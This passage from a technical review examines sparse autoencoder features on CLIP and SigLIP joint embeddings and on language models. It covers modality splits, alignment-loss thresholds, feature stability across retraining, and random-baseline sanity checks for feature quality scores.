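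This argument depends on allowing only one active feature. With two, an autoencoder could use a shared direction halfway between $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ and correct it with a second direction, as in the banana example, and the split would no longer give a lower squared error. Real autoencoders for these embeddings use 5 to 64 active features. The proof therefore shows how different directions can cause a split, but not that they must.

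An autoencoder with fewer than $2n$ features has to merge some directions. For two directions with equal mean squared strength and a cosine of $\rho$, the best single replacement lies halfway between them, and the two reconstruction errors add up to $1 - \rho$ times that mean squared strength. Merging the closest directions therefore adds the least error, whatever they represent. Suppose the direction for bananas in photographs has a cosine of 0.6 with the direction for bananas in captions and 0.8 with the direction for lemons in photographs. Merging the two banana directions would add an error of 0.4 times the mean squared strength, but merging the two photograph directions would add only 0.2 times. An autoencoder that is one feature short would therefore use one feature for both fruits in photographs and a separate feature for bananas in captions.

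Limiting the dictionary's size is therefore an unreliable way to find shared concepts. It favoured shared concepts in the earlier banana example only because all concepts had the same offset.

### When an alignment loss forces a merge

Lee and colleagues also calculate how strong an alignment loss must be to merge two directions. They use a single concept and a simplified equal-energy loss, which rewards the dot product of the image and caption codes with weight $\lambda$.

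Take two directions with a cosine of 0.6. If each has its own feature, the reconstructions are exact, but the codes have nothing in common and earn no reward. If the two share a feature, its best direction is halfway between them and has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$ with each. The squared error is then 0.2 of the concept's mean squared strength for images and another 0.2 for captions. The reward is $0.89 \times 0.89 = 0.8$ times $\lambda$, in the same units. Merging pays when $0.8\lambda$ exceeds 0.4, so the threshold is $\lambda = 0.5$. For any positive cosine $\rho$, the threshold is

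$$\lambda^* = \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

and the error in each modality is $(1-\rho)/2$ of the mean squared strength. The group-sparse loss has a similar threshold. It also has an upper limit, about 1.26 for a cosine of 0.6, beyond which the penalty on feature strengths is so heavy that the autoencoder does best by switching the concept's features off.

| Cosine between directions | Threshold, equal-energy loss | Threshold, group-sparse loss | Error after merging, per modality |
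|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (mean of the 65 categories) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 0.73 (most stable 5%) | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The group-sparse thresholds, including the upper limit, are multiples of the concept's mean squared strength divided by its mean strength.

Lee and colleagues conclude that alignment losses achieve sharing only by reducing accuracy. Their formula suggests that this didn't happen in the dictionaries of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who gave the alignment loss a weight of about 0.0001. That loss rewards the cosine of the codes instead of the dot product, which lowers the threshold for this example from 0.5 to 0.4, still thousands of times larger than the weight. If Dhimoïla and colleagues averaged the squared error over CLIP's 512 dimensions during training instead of summing it, the weight counts for 512 times as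 much, but the loss would still merge only directions with a cosine above about 0.95.

Although the loss was weak, sharing increased greatly in the dictionary for CLIP ViT-B/32. A loss this weak can't have forced together many directions 60 degrees apart. It more probably favored a dictionary with more sharing among those that were almost equally accurate. Such alternatives can exist because the autoencoder has 20 active features and can put what two directions have in common into one feature and the remainder into others.

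### Separate autoencoders, matched afterwards

Lee and colleagues propose a method that avoids merging. They train separate autoencoders for images and text, then measure how strongly each text feature correlates with each image feature over matched image-text pairs. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They then give each text feature the number of its image partner, leaving all the directions unchanged.

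The comparison used CLIP ViT-B/32. All methods were trained on 2.8 million captioned web images and used 32 active features per input. Each had the same total number of parameters, so the separate autoencoders had half as many features each. Image-to-text recall@1 is the percentage of COCO images for which a correct caption ranks first when the codes are compared by cosine similarity.

| Method | Squared error, COCO | Image-to-text recall@1 | Text-to-image recall@1 | ImageNet accuracy |
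|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
| With equal-energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching afterwards more than doubled recall and kept the error low. The group-sparse loss did slightly better on ImageNet, and its lead was often larger elsewhere. It had the higher ImageNet accuracy in six of the seven combinations of model, sparsity and autoencoder type that Lee and colleagues tested. For CLIP ViT-L/14, it reached 45.0%, compared with 35.9% for separate autoencoders. Even the plain shared autoencoder did better than the separate ones on that model, at 38.9%.

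The two alignment losses might have done better in their original settings. Lee and colleagues added them to an ordinary TopK autoencoder, but Dhimoïla and colleagues designed theirs for matching pursuit, and Kaushik and colleagues combined theirs with random masking and separate constants for each modality. The equal-energy loss raised the squared error only from 0.090 to 0.091. Merging directions with a cosine near 0.5 should discard about a quarter of their squared strength, so the loss probably merged very few. Its recall of 4.7 varied by 1.9 between runs and is hard to distinguish from the plain autoencoder's 6.1. Because the loss did little in this setting, its result doesn't show that shared features work badly.

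The baseline is also weak. Kaushik and colleagues trained an ordinary TopK autoencoder on similar data, with the same dictionary size and sparsity, and it reached 30.3% on ImageNet, nearly twice the baseline's 15.7%. They used a more accurate CLIP model, ViT-B/16, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

A more important missing comparison is a plain shared autoencoder whose features are matched after training. The separate autoencoders' features are matched using image–caption pairs, and the same step could be applied to the shared one, since most of its problem is that images and captions activate different features. Without that control, the gain from 6.1 to 16.0 could come mostly from the matching, so it is weak evidence that separate training finds better directions. The nearly equal reconstruction errors, 0.089 and 0.090, suggest that separate training by itself changes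 little.

COCO's object labels provide a more direct test of the matching. For each of the 65 categories, Lee and colleagues found the image feature that best identified pictures containing the object and, independently, the text feature that best identified captions mentioning it. Their matching had paired these two features in 29 categories. In the shared autoencoder, the same feature was best for both modalities in 16 categories. The equal-energy loss raised this to 18. The group-sparse loss lowered it to 5 despite good ImageNet accuracy, so preserving overall similarity evidently does not ensure that individual features match.

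Lee and colleagues also used the matched features to change embeddings. For each object category, they chose a text feature, took the direction of the matched image feature, and added it to the embeddings of photographs without the object. Searches with the changed embeddings found pictures of the object more reliably than when the same procedure used the shared autoencoders. Many of the matched pairs must therefore have related meanings, even where their labels differ.

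One-to-one matching may still be too simple. In a separate comparison, Lee and colleagues replaced the matching with a rotation that could blend features, and image-to-text recall@1 rose from 18.7 to 25.5. A text feature often seems to correspond to a combination of image features. This result suggests that the autoencoders divide meanings differently in images and in text, whereas "same concept, different directions" assumes that each modality has exactly one direction for the concept.

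### Where the two accounts conflict

As descriptions of the embeddings, the two accounts are closer than they appear. Any two directions of length one can be rewritten as a common part plus a remainder that has opposite signs in the two modalities:

$$\phi = \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}\; c + \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}\; e, \qquad \psi = \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\rho}{2}}\; c - \sqrt{\tfrac{1-\rho}{2}}\; e$$

Here $c$ is the direction halfway between them and $e$ is at a right angle to it. At the mean distance of 0.511, the common part has 74% of the squared length. Two "surfboard" directions are therefore equivalent to one shared surfboard direction plus a remainder specific to each modality. Dhimoïla and colleagues built their artificial data around the same kind of equivalence, in which a dictionary of shared features with small additions produces the same vectors as a dictionary of separate directions.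 An image and its caption would still match if the remainders were removed, so Lee and colleagues' measurements are compatible with the finding that search still mostly works after single-modality features are removed.

Lee and colleagues attribute a modality split to a real difference between image and text directions, but Dhimoïla and colleagues found a split in artificial data that had no such difference.

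Lee and colleagues ran their own test on artificial data and found nearly the opposite. The data had 1,024 shared concepts and 512 specific to each modality, with about 15 concepts active per embedding. When the image and text directions of shared concepts were identical, a shared autoencoder recovered them better than separate ones did. When the directions were close but not identical, the shared autoencoder tended to merge them, even though its 8,192 features were more than enough to represent all 3,072 directions separately. When the two directions were 0.5 apart, training separate autoencoders and then matching their features recovered and aligned the features better than training with either alignment loss.

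The most likely reason for the disagreement is the modality gap. Every artificial embedding in the study by Dhimoïla and colleagues contains a strong modality-specific feature that separates images from text. In the data of Lee and colleagues, modality-specific concepts are as rare as any others, so none acts as an offset. CLIP has a large gap, like the data on which the plain autoencoder split concepts wrongly. This explanation is not certain, because the type of autoencoder also differed: Dhimoïla and colleagues used matching pursuit. Either way, a split can appear whether or not the directions differ, so it is poor evidence for either account.

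The remainders would provide better evidence. On the shared-feature account, they should consist of a few modality-specific features that many concepts have in common, such as photographic style or the usual wording of captions, so a shared dictionary would need few extra directions. On the account of Lee and colleagues, each concept could have its own remainder, and a shared dictionary would need about as many directions as a split one. One could test this by subtracting the text direction from the image direction for each of the 65 categories and counting how many dimensions the differences occupy. Neither group reports this count.

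The evidence is mixed. Subtracting each modality's average did not make CLIP's images and captions indistinguishable, so the remainders are more than one constant offset. But if every concept had its own large remainder, an aligned dictionary would need more active features to stay accurate, and it didn't in most of the models Dhimoïla and colleagues studied.

The answer may also depend on the model. For OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the plain shared autoencoder of Lee and colleagues reached an image-to-text recall@1 of 26.5, close to the 27.4 for separate autoencoders with matching. Dhimoïla and colleagues also found the most sharing without any alignment loss in this model. They found the least in CLIP ViT-B/32, where separate autoencoders had their largest relative advantage in Lee and colleagues' comparison. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 doesn't fit this pattern, because separate autoencoders raised recall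 from 8.9 to 21.0 even though its plain dictionary already had a lot of sharing.

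## Do the same features return when the autoencoder is retrained?

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, and different starts can produce different dictionaries. If a "surfboard" feature appears in one run and never again, it may be an accident of that run. Papadimitriou and colleagues retrained their autoencoder several times. The features with the most energy returned almost unchanged, but most of the others did not. They concluded that the high-energy features are a reliable basis for interpreting the model. Studies of language models and image encoders suggest that a feature can also return for other reasons.

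### Matching two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary. Feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 3,000 in the next, so a comparison has to pair them up first. One-to-one matching gives every feature in the first dictionary a different partner in the second, and chooses the arrangement with the highest total similarity. The stability score is the average similarity of the resulting pairs:

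$$S(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $\pi$ pairs each of the $c$ features with its partner, and the Hungarian algorithm again finds the best assignment. If all directions have length one, comparing a dictionary with a reordered copy of itself gives a score of 1.

The best assignment does not always pair a feature with its nearest neighbour. Suppose feature A has a cosine of 0.9 with X and 0.8 with Y, while B has a cosine of 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. Pairing A with X leaves B with Y, for an average of 0.5. Pairing A with Y and B with X raises the average to 0.8.

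Unrelated dictionaries score above zero, because at least one of the thousands of possible partners for each feature will be slightly similar to it. By a rough calculation, two sets of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the embedding size of SigLIP 2's base model, would score about 0.1.

### The strong features return

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The average score between runs was 0.16 over all 4,096 features. It was 0.92 over only the 512 features with the most energy in each run, which account for about 99% of the total energy.

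The top 512 features contribute about 0.115 to the overall average of 0.16, so the remaining 3,584 can average at most about 0.05, which is lower than random directions of length one would score. This may be because the study allows directions shorter than one, which lowers the dot products in the score. If many of the rarely used directions are short, 0.16 understates how similar their angles are, though they are still unlikely to match well.

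The researchers also trained autoencoders on seven mixtures of image and text embeddings, ranging from five images per text to five texts per image. Mixtures with more images produced more image features, and likewise for text. The high-energy features stayed in similar places, so the researchers conclude that these features do not simply reflect the training data.

The comparison of mixtures is weaker evidence than the seed experiment. The researchers judged the mixtures from two-dimensional UMAP maps of the dictionaries, which can distort distances, and they report no stability scores between mixtures. Every mixture contained both images and text, so every autoencoder had to reconstruct both sides of the modality gap. Features that supply the centres of the image and caption clouds would therefore return in all seven cases.

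### Retraining on language models

The pattern is similar in language models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order. They matched features between the two autoencoders twice, once by their dictionary directions and once by their encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

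Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match in another run. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The features shared by all nine tended to be active often. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input lowered the overlap between runs, while longer training raised it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% returned in at most 5%. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. As in the SigLIP 2 result, the features that contribute most to the reconstruction are also the ones that return. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled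 off at about 8%.

The features also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared BatchTopK autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million. By Paulo and Belrose's criterion, 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million activations, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on smaller samples had reconstruction accuracy close to the reference's, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether the features would change with more data.

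Even these percentages may be too high for independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs of matched features from a related experiment, and in two of them the features have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be extremely unlikely with thousands of positions, unless the two runs started from the same weights.

Papadimitriou and colleagues used only 600,000 embeddings, though each one summarises a whole image or caption, so this number isn't directly comparable to the token counts for language models. All five of their seed runs used the same embeddings, so the score of 0.92 doesn't show whether the strong features would return with a different collection of images and captions.

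### A more stable autoencoder, or a shared start?

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make the features more stable by restricting where directions can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of real data points. In practice, the method uses a fixed set $C$ of up to 32,000 cluster centres and allows a small correction $\Lambda$:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to one. On DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, the stability score was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder, and the reconstructions were almost equally accurate.

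Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a problem with this comparison. The archetypal dictionaries all started out identical, while the ordinary autoencoders started from different random directions. This is because the public code initially sets $W$ to the identity matrix, which makes each starting dictionary a copy of the cluster centres, and every run uses the same centres.

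They separated the effect of the constraint from that of the shared start. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched features in two runs, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

| Autoencoder | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

An ordinary TopK autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal autoencoder random starts on Pythia-160M, its runs moved closer together, but more slowly than those of ordinary autoencoders. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

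These tests used photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model, with no search for better settings. They show that the original comparison does not establish a stabilising effect, though the constraint might have one elsewhere. The constraint may also have other benefits. In Fel and colleagues' tests on collages of known objects, archetypal features identified the objects with 94% accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81% for TopK. The criticism does not address that result, but starting from cluster centres could have contributed to it too.

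Brzozowski and Chung's other objection applies directly to joint embeddings. If the data lie far from the origin, directions near the data all share a large component along the mean, so they look alike whatever else they represent. The average cosine between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30 before subtracting the mean and about zero afterwards.

CLIP's image and caption embeddings are even more concentrated, so a feature that mostly represents the average caption embedding would have a high cosine similarity with any similar feature in another run. Almost any pairing of the near-constant caption features that Dhimoïla and colleagues found would look stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many high-energy features separate images from text almost perfectly, as such features would. The score of 0.92 may therefore partly measure how reliably an autoencoder finds the separate clusters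 of image and caption embeddings.

A simple control would pair each strong feature with a randomly chosen strong feature for the same modality from another run. If those pairs also had a cosine near 0.9, the stability score would be little evidence that the same concepts return. The study reports neither this baseline nor a score computed after removing each modality's average from the directions.

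### Do matched features have the same effect?

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched features by their effect on an image encoder. The encoder divides a photograph into patches and updates one vector per patch at each layer. Li trained autoencoders with different seeds on the vectors at one layer, removed one feature's contribution from every patch's vector, and ran the remaining layers. Li then repeated this with the matching feature from another seed and compared how the two removals changed the encoder's output.

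If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its match, the output error over a set of images is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}$$

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The error is 0.25 for a match that has the same effect at half the size, and 1 for a match with no effect. Li fixed this limit before measuring the three settings in the table. Each setting had five autoencoders and 2,560 matched pairs, scored on 500 photographs the autoencoders had not seen. A match is strong if the cosine between the two features' directions and the cosine between their encoder weights both exceed 0.7.

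| Setting | Features per dictionary | Active per patch | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

All the matches that passed were strong, but many strong matches failed, including 208 of the 512 in DINOv2's layer 6. The usual criterion for a shared feature therefore overstates how often two features do the same thing. When a feature had to pass with its match in all four other runs, the shares that passed fell to 8%, 33% and 58%.

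Dictionary size seems to explain much of the difference between the settings. In a pilot on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of pairs passed with a dictionary of 6,144 features. Halving the dictionary raised the share to 70%. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries.

### Why similar directions can have different effects

Before the later layers run, the error depends on how similar the two features' contributions are:

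$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of their strengths across all patches, and $r$ is the overall strength of the match relative to the first feature. Suppose both directions represent wheels and have a cosine of 0.95, but one feature is active mainly on bicycles and the other mainly on cars. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and $r$ is 1, the error is 1.43, which is worse than removing nothing. If $\rho$ is 0.95 instead, the error falls to about 0.20.

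Li used this formula to predict which pairs would pass, and it was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. A rule based on the cosines of the directions and encoder weights was wrong for 57 to 86. The later layers can still change the outcome. For one pair, the error was 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new photographs.

A feature might also fail because the second autoencoder splits it into several features. Li tested this by replacing the single match with up to eight features, but the number of features that passed barely changed. In the setting with the smaller dictionary, it rose from 1,790 to 1,795. Using a fitted combination of all the second autoencoder's features raised it only to 1,852.

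### What the controls rule out

None of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed when the second autoencoder had random, untrained directions. This is a weak control, because such pairs were almost certain to fail whatever the trained features represented. At the edited layer, the error is at least $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so a pair can pass there only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. The best match among thousands of random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1.

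Two other controls kept the learned directions. In one, Li copied an autoencoder and shuffled its encoder weights among the features, so each direction had a perfect match that was active on the wrong patches. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting. In the other, Li shuffled the matches between trained features, and again none passed. Arbitrary pairs of features therefore do not pass the test.

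Li also trained autoencoders on artificial vectors with the same variances and correlations as the real patch vectors but no other structure. Of the 2,560 pairs matching a real feature with one learned from the artificial vectors, none passed for SigLIP and one passed for the smaller DINOv2 dictionary. Li did not run this control for layer 6. This suggests that the real features depend on more than correlations between coordinates. But two autoencoders trained on the artificial vectors might still agree with each other, and comparing them would show how much agreement the method produces on its own.

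### From patches to joint embeddings

Li's SigLIP result concerns vectors for small patches inside the image encoder. The autoencoders never received text, so the 41% cannot be used as an estimate for Papadimitriou and colleagues' features. Li also measured how the same edits affected the single vector that SigLIP produces for a whole image. In that test, 1,094 of the 2,560 pairs (43%) passed, but the edited features still came from patches.

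A similar test would take much less compute for an autoencoder trained on finished embeddings, because there are no later layers to run. The formula above gives the exact output error before any rescaling to length one. The directions of the strong SigLIP 2 features had an average cosine of 0.92. At that value, a pair could pass only if the cosine between the two features' strengths was at least 0.94. Papadimitriou and colleagues report only the similarity of the directions, so it isn't known how many of their stable features would pass.

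### Mistakes can return too

Retraining an autoencoder can reproduce the same mistake. In the banana example with one active feature, the split dictionary has the lower error wherever training starts, so retraining would tend to produce it again even if the model stored one banana direction and a modality offset. Likewise, the false single-modality features that Dhimoïla and colleagues saw in artificial data would count as stable if most runs learned them.

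Stability can also come from a simpler or more restricted method. On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues measured a stability of 0.925 for Semi-NMF, but it explained only 67% of the variance, compared with 90% for TopK. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more active features made a TopK dictionary more accurate but less stable. The share of unstable features rose from 5% at 32 active features to 12% at 80. Choosing the most stable setting could therefore favour too few active features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that autoencoders mix separate concepts when too few are active.

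The stable features of the trained GPT-2 must still depend on something it learned, even if they don't correspond one-to-one to the concepts it uses. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.

A feature that does not return can still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also found the plane but divided it differently each time, so a feature in it returned in only about a quarter of the runs, even though all 20 were real. In a language model, Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its best match in the other run had a cosine of only 0.10, yet its description was accurate enough to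 predict where it was active.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found coherent but rare features, including one for yaks. Energy is an average over the whole dataset, so features for common subjects tend to have more of it. A yak feature that activates at a strength of 0.5 on one input in 10,000 has an energy of 0.00005. A feature for "two women" that activates at the same strength on one input in 100 has 100 times as much. But on a photograph of a yak, the yak feature could do more to identify the right caption than any of the 512 features with the highest energy.

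## Do the usual quality scores tell learned features from random ones?

Retraining can't settle whether a rare feature, such as the one for yaks, is meaningful. Researchers therefore also score features directly, for example by how well a language model can describe them or how well they predict a human label. These scores are informative only if random features score lower than learned ones. Several popular scores fail this test or barely pass it, partly because most scores depend only on when a feature is active, not on its direction.

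### When the true features are known

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where they could count how many true features an autoencoder had found. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They matched the autoencoders to the data, with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, but nobody knows the corresponding numbers for CLIP.

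In the simpler version of the test, all the true features were active equally often. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues chose, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction it learned. JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so that a small group of features must give a rough reconstruction on its own. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to determine the features, so the other three types failed for some other reason. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active features for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

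In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The low recovery rates are therefore less worrying for common concepts than for rare ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries for SigLIP 2 may have the same weakness, since only their strongest features reappeared after retraining.

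The recovery rates probably don't apply to CLIP. The artificial space had 32 features per dimension, while a dictionary of 4,096 features for CLIP's 512 dimensions has 8. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's much less crowded data, with 50 features in 100 dimensions, BatchTopK found every feature. But nobody knows how crowded CLIP's space is, and the methods ranked in the same order on a benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active features on that benchmark, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest learned direction was 0.83 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK, although BatchTopK explained 89% of the variance.

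### Autoencoders with random parts

On a real model, nobody knows the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B while keeping some of their parts random, and compared them with fully trained ones. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions, which can move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
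- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights. It learns the directions and the threshold for activity.

They graded these autoencoders in several ways. For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate it. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5. The probing score is the accuracy of a simple classifier that uses only the feature most strongly associated with a property, such as whether a review is positive. The editing score averages how often changing feature strengths alters a chosen fact, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, and how often it leaves other facts unchanged.

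In the paper's main comparison, the random baselines score about the same as a fully trained BatchTopK autoencoder: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline scores come from two different models. The probing score is from the frozen decoder, and the other two are from the soft-frozen decoder. The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active features.

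| What stays random | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions, cosine with start at least 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions, cosine with start at least 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Directions, cosine with start at least 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Directions, completely | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
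| Directions, completely, but drawn to match the data's correlations | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every measure. Completely random directions do well on probing but reach only about 0.56 on editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would leave all the other facts alone. On a later layer of Gemma 2 and on Llama 3 8B, the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. Hardly any edits seem to have worked in these cases, so the scores are weak evidence that random features edit as well as learned ones.

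Across both models, the trained autoencoders scored significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each version had only three training runs, so some of the remaining differences may be real but too small to detect. From results like these, Shi and colleagues conclude that the frozen baselines limit what one can conclude from particular scores. They also point to a causal test on a sentence-completion task that does distinguish a frozen decoder from trained dictionaries.

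### How random is the soft-frozen baseline?

A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. It can then have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that start, so a feature could have a "surfboard" component of 0.6 and a random component of 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any random starting direction. They conclude that the baseline must work by combining nearly fixed random directions. Their calculation rules out close alignment with the true features, but partial alignment may be enough to explain the baseline's scores. The table supports this reading, because the editing score falls from 0.73 to 0.68 as the limit tightens, and to 0.56 when the directions can't move at all.

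Probing scores hardly change over the same rows, because they depend only on feature strengths, which the encoder sets, and the encoder can learn freely in those rows. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder also determines. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. A feature can therefore have a sensible label and be active on the right inputs while much of its direction is left over from the random start.

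Bridge scores depend on the similarity of two features' directions, so it would be a serious problem if those directions stayed close to their random starts. The retraining results are evidence against this for the strongest features in SigLIP 2. If two runs had each kept a cosine of 0.8 with their own random start, matched directions could have a cosine of only about 0.36, because the two starts are unrelated. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured an average of 0.92 for the 512 strongest features, so training must have determined most of those directions. The other 3,584 features matched so poorly that their directions could still be mostly random.

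Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen versions of TopK were competitive with trained ones on Gemma 2. They infer that TopK's excellent recovery on artificial data came from the simplified setting. This doesn't follow, because they themselves argue that these scores can't detect whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features.

Their one experiment on a vision-language model is small. They took existing autoencoders for four internal layers of CLIP ViT-B/32, made untrained copies with random weights, and looked at the images that activated rare features in each. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison has no numerical score and includes only features active on fewer than 0.1% of images, which an autoencoder is least likely to learn well. It also covers internal layers rather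 than finished embeddings.

### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

Another check trains the autoencoder normally but removes what the underlying model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with those models before any training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size. They also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector.

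The researchers scored 100 features per autoencoder by giving a language model a description of each feature and asking whether the highlighted words were the ones that activated it. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the smallest models, the trained versions scored more clearly above the random ones.

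The features themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word or word-piece $t$. The entropy is zero if only one word activates the feature. In random models it was usually low. Typical features responded to "Fest" or "trainers" and nothing else, which makes them very easy to describe. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, and some features were both spread over many words and well described.

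A random network can pass on structure that is already in its input. If a vector $x$ is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$ with the directions as columns of $D$, then multiplying it by any matrix $M$ gives $Mx = (MD)z$. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse code $z$, so an autoencoder can still find it. In small experiments, untrained networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results, and they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that most stable features disappeared when GPT-2 had random weights, which suggests that autoencoders do find something extra in trained models.

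An untrained image encoder could still pass on simple properties of the pixels, even though images don't consist of recurring words. A feature for black-and-white photographs, one of Papadimitriou and colleagues' examples, might appear without any training. The modality split might too, since *Mind the Gap* found that untrained encoders already map their inputs into separate cones. A link between that image feature and captions that say "black and white" would be much less likely to arise by chance, because an untrained model has no information about which captions belong to which images.

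### How similar are the images?

For vision models, a widely cited score measures whether the images that activate a feature look alike. Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), call it the monosemanticity score, because a monosemantic feature has a single meaning. They first rescale a feature's strengths so that the lowest over all images becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is then a weighted average over pairs of images:

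$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m}$$

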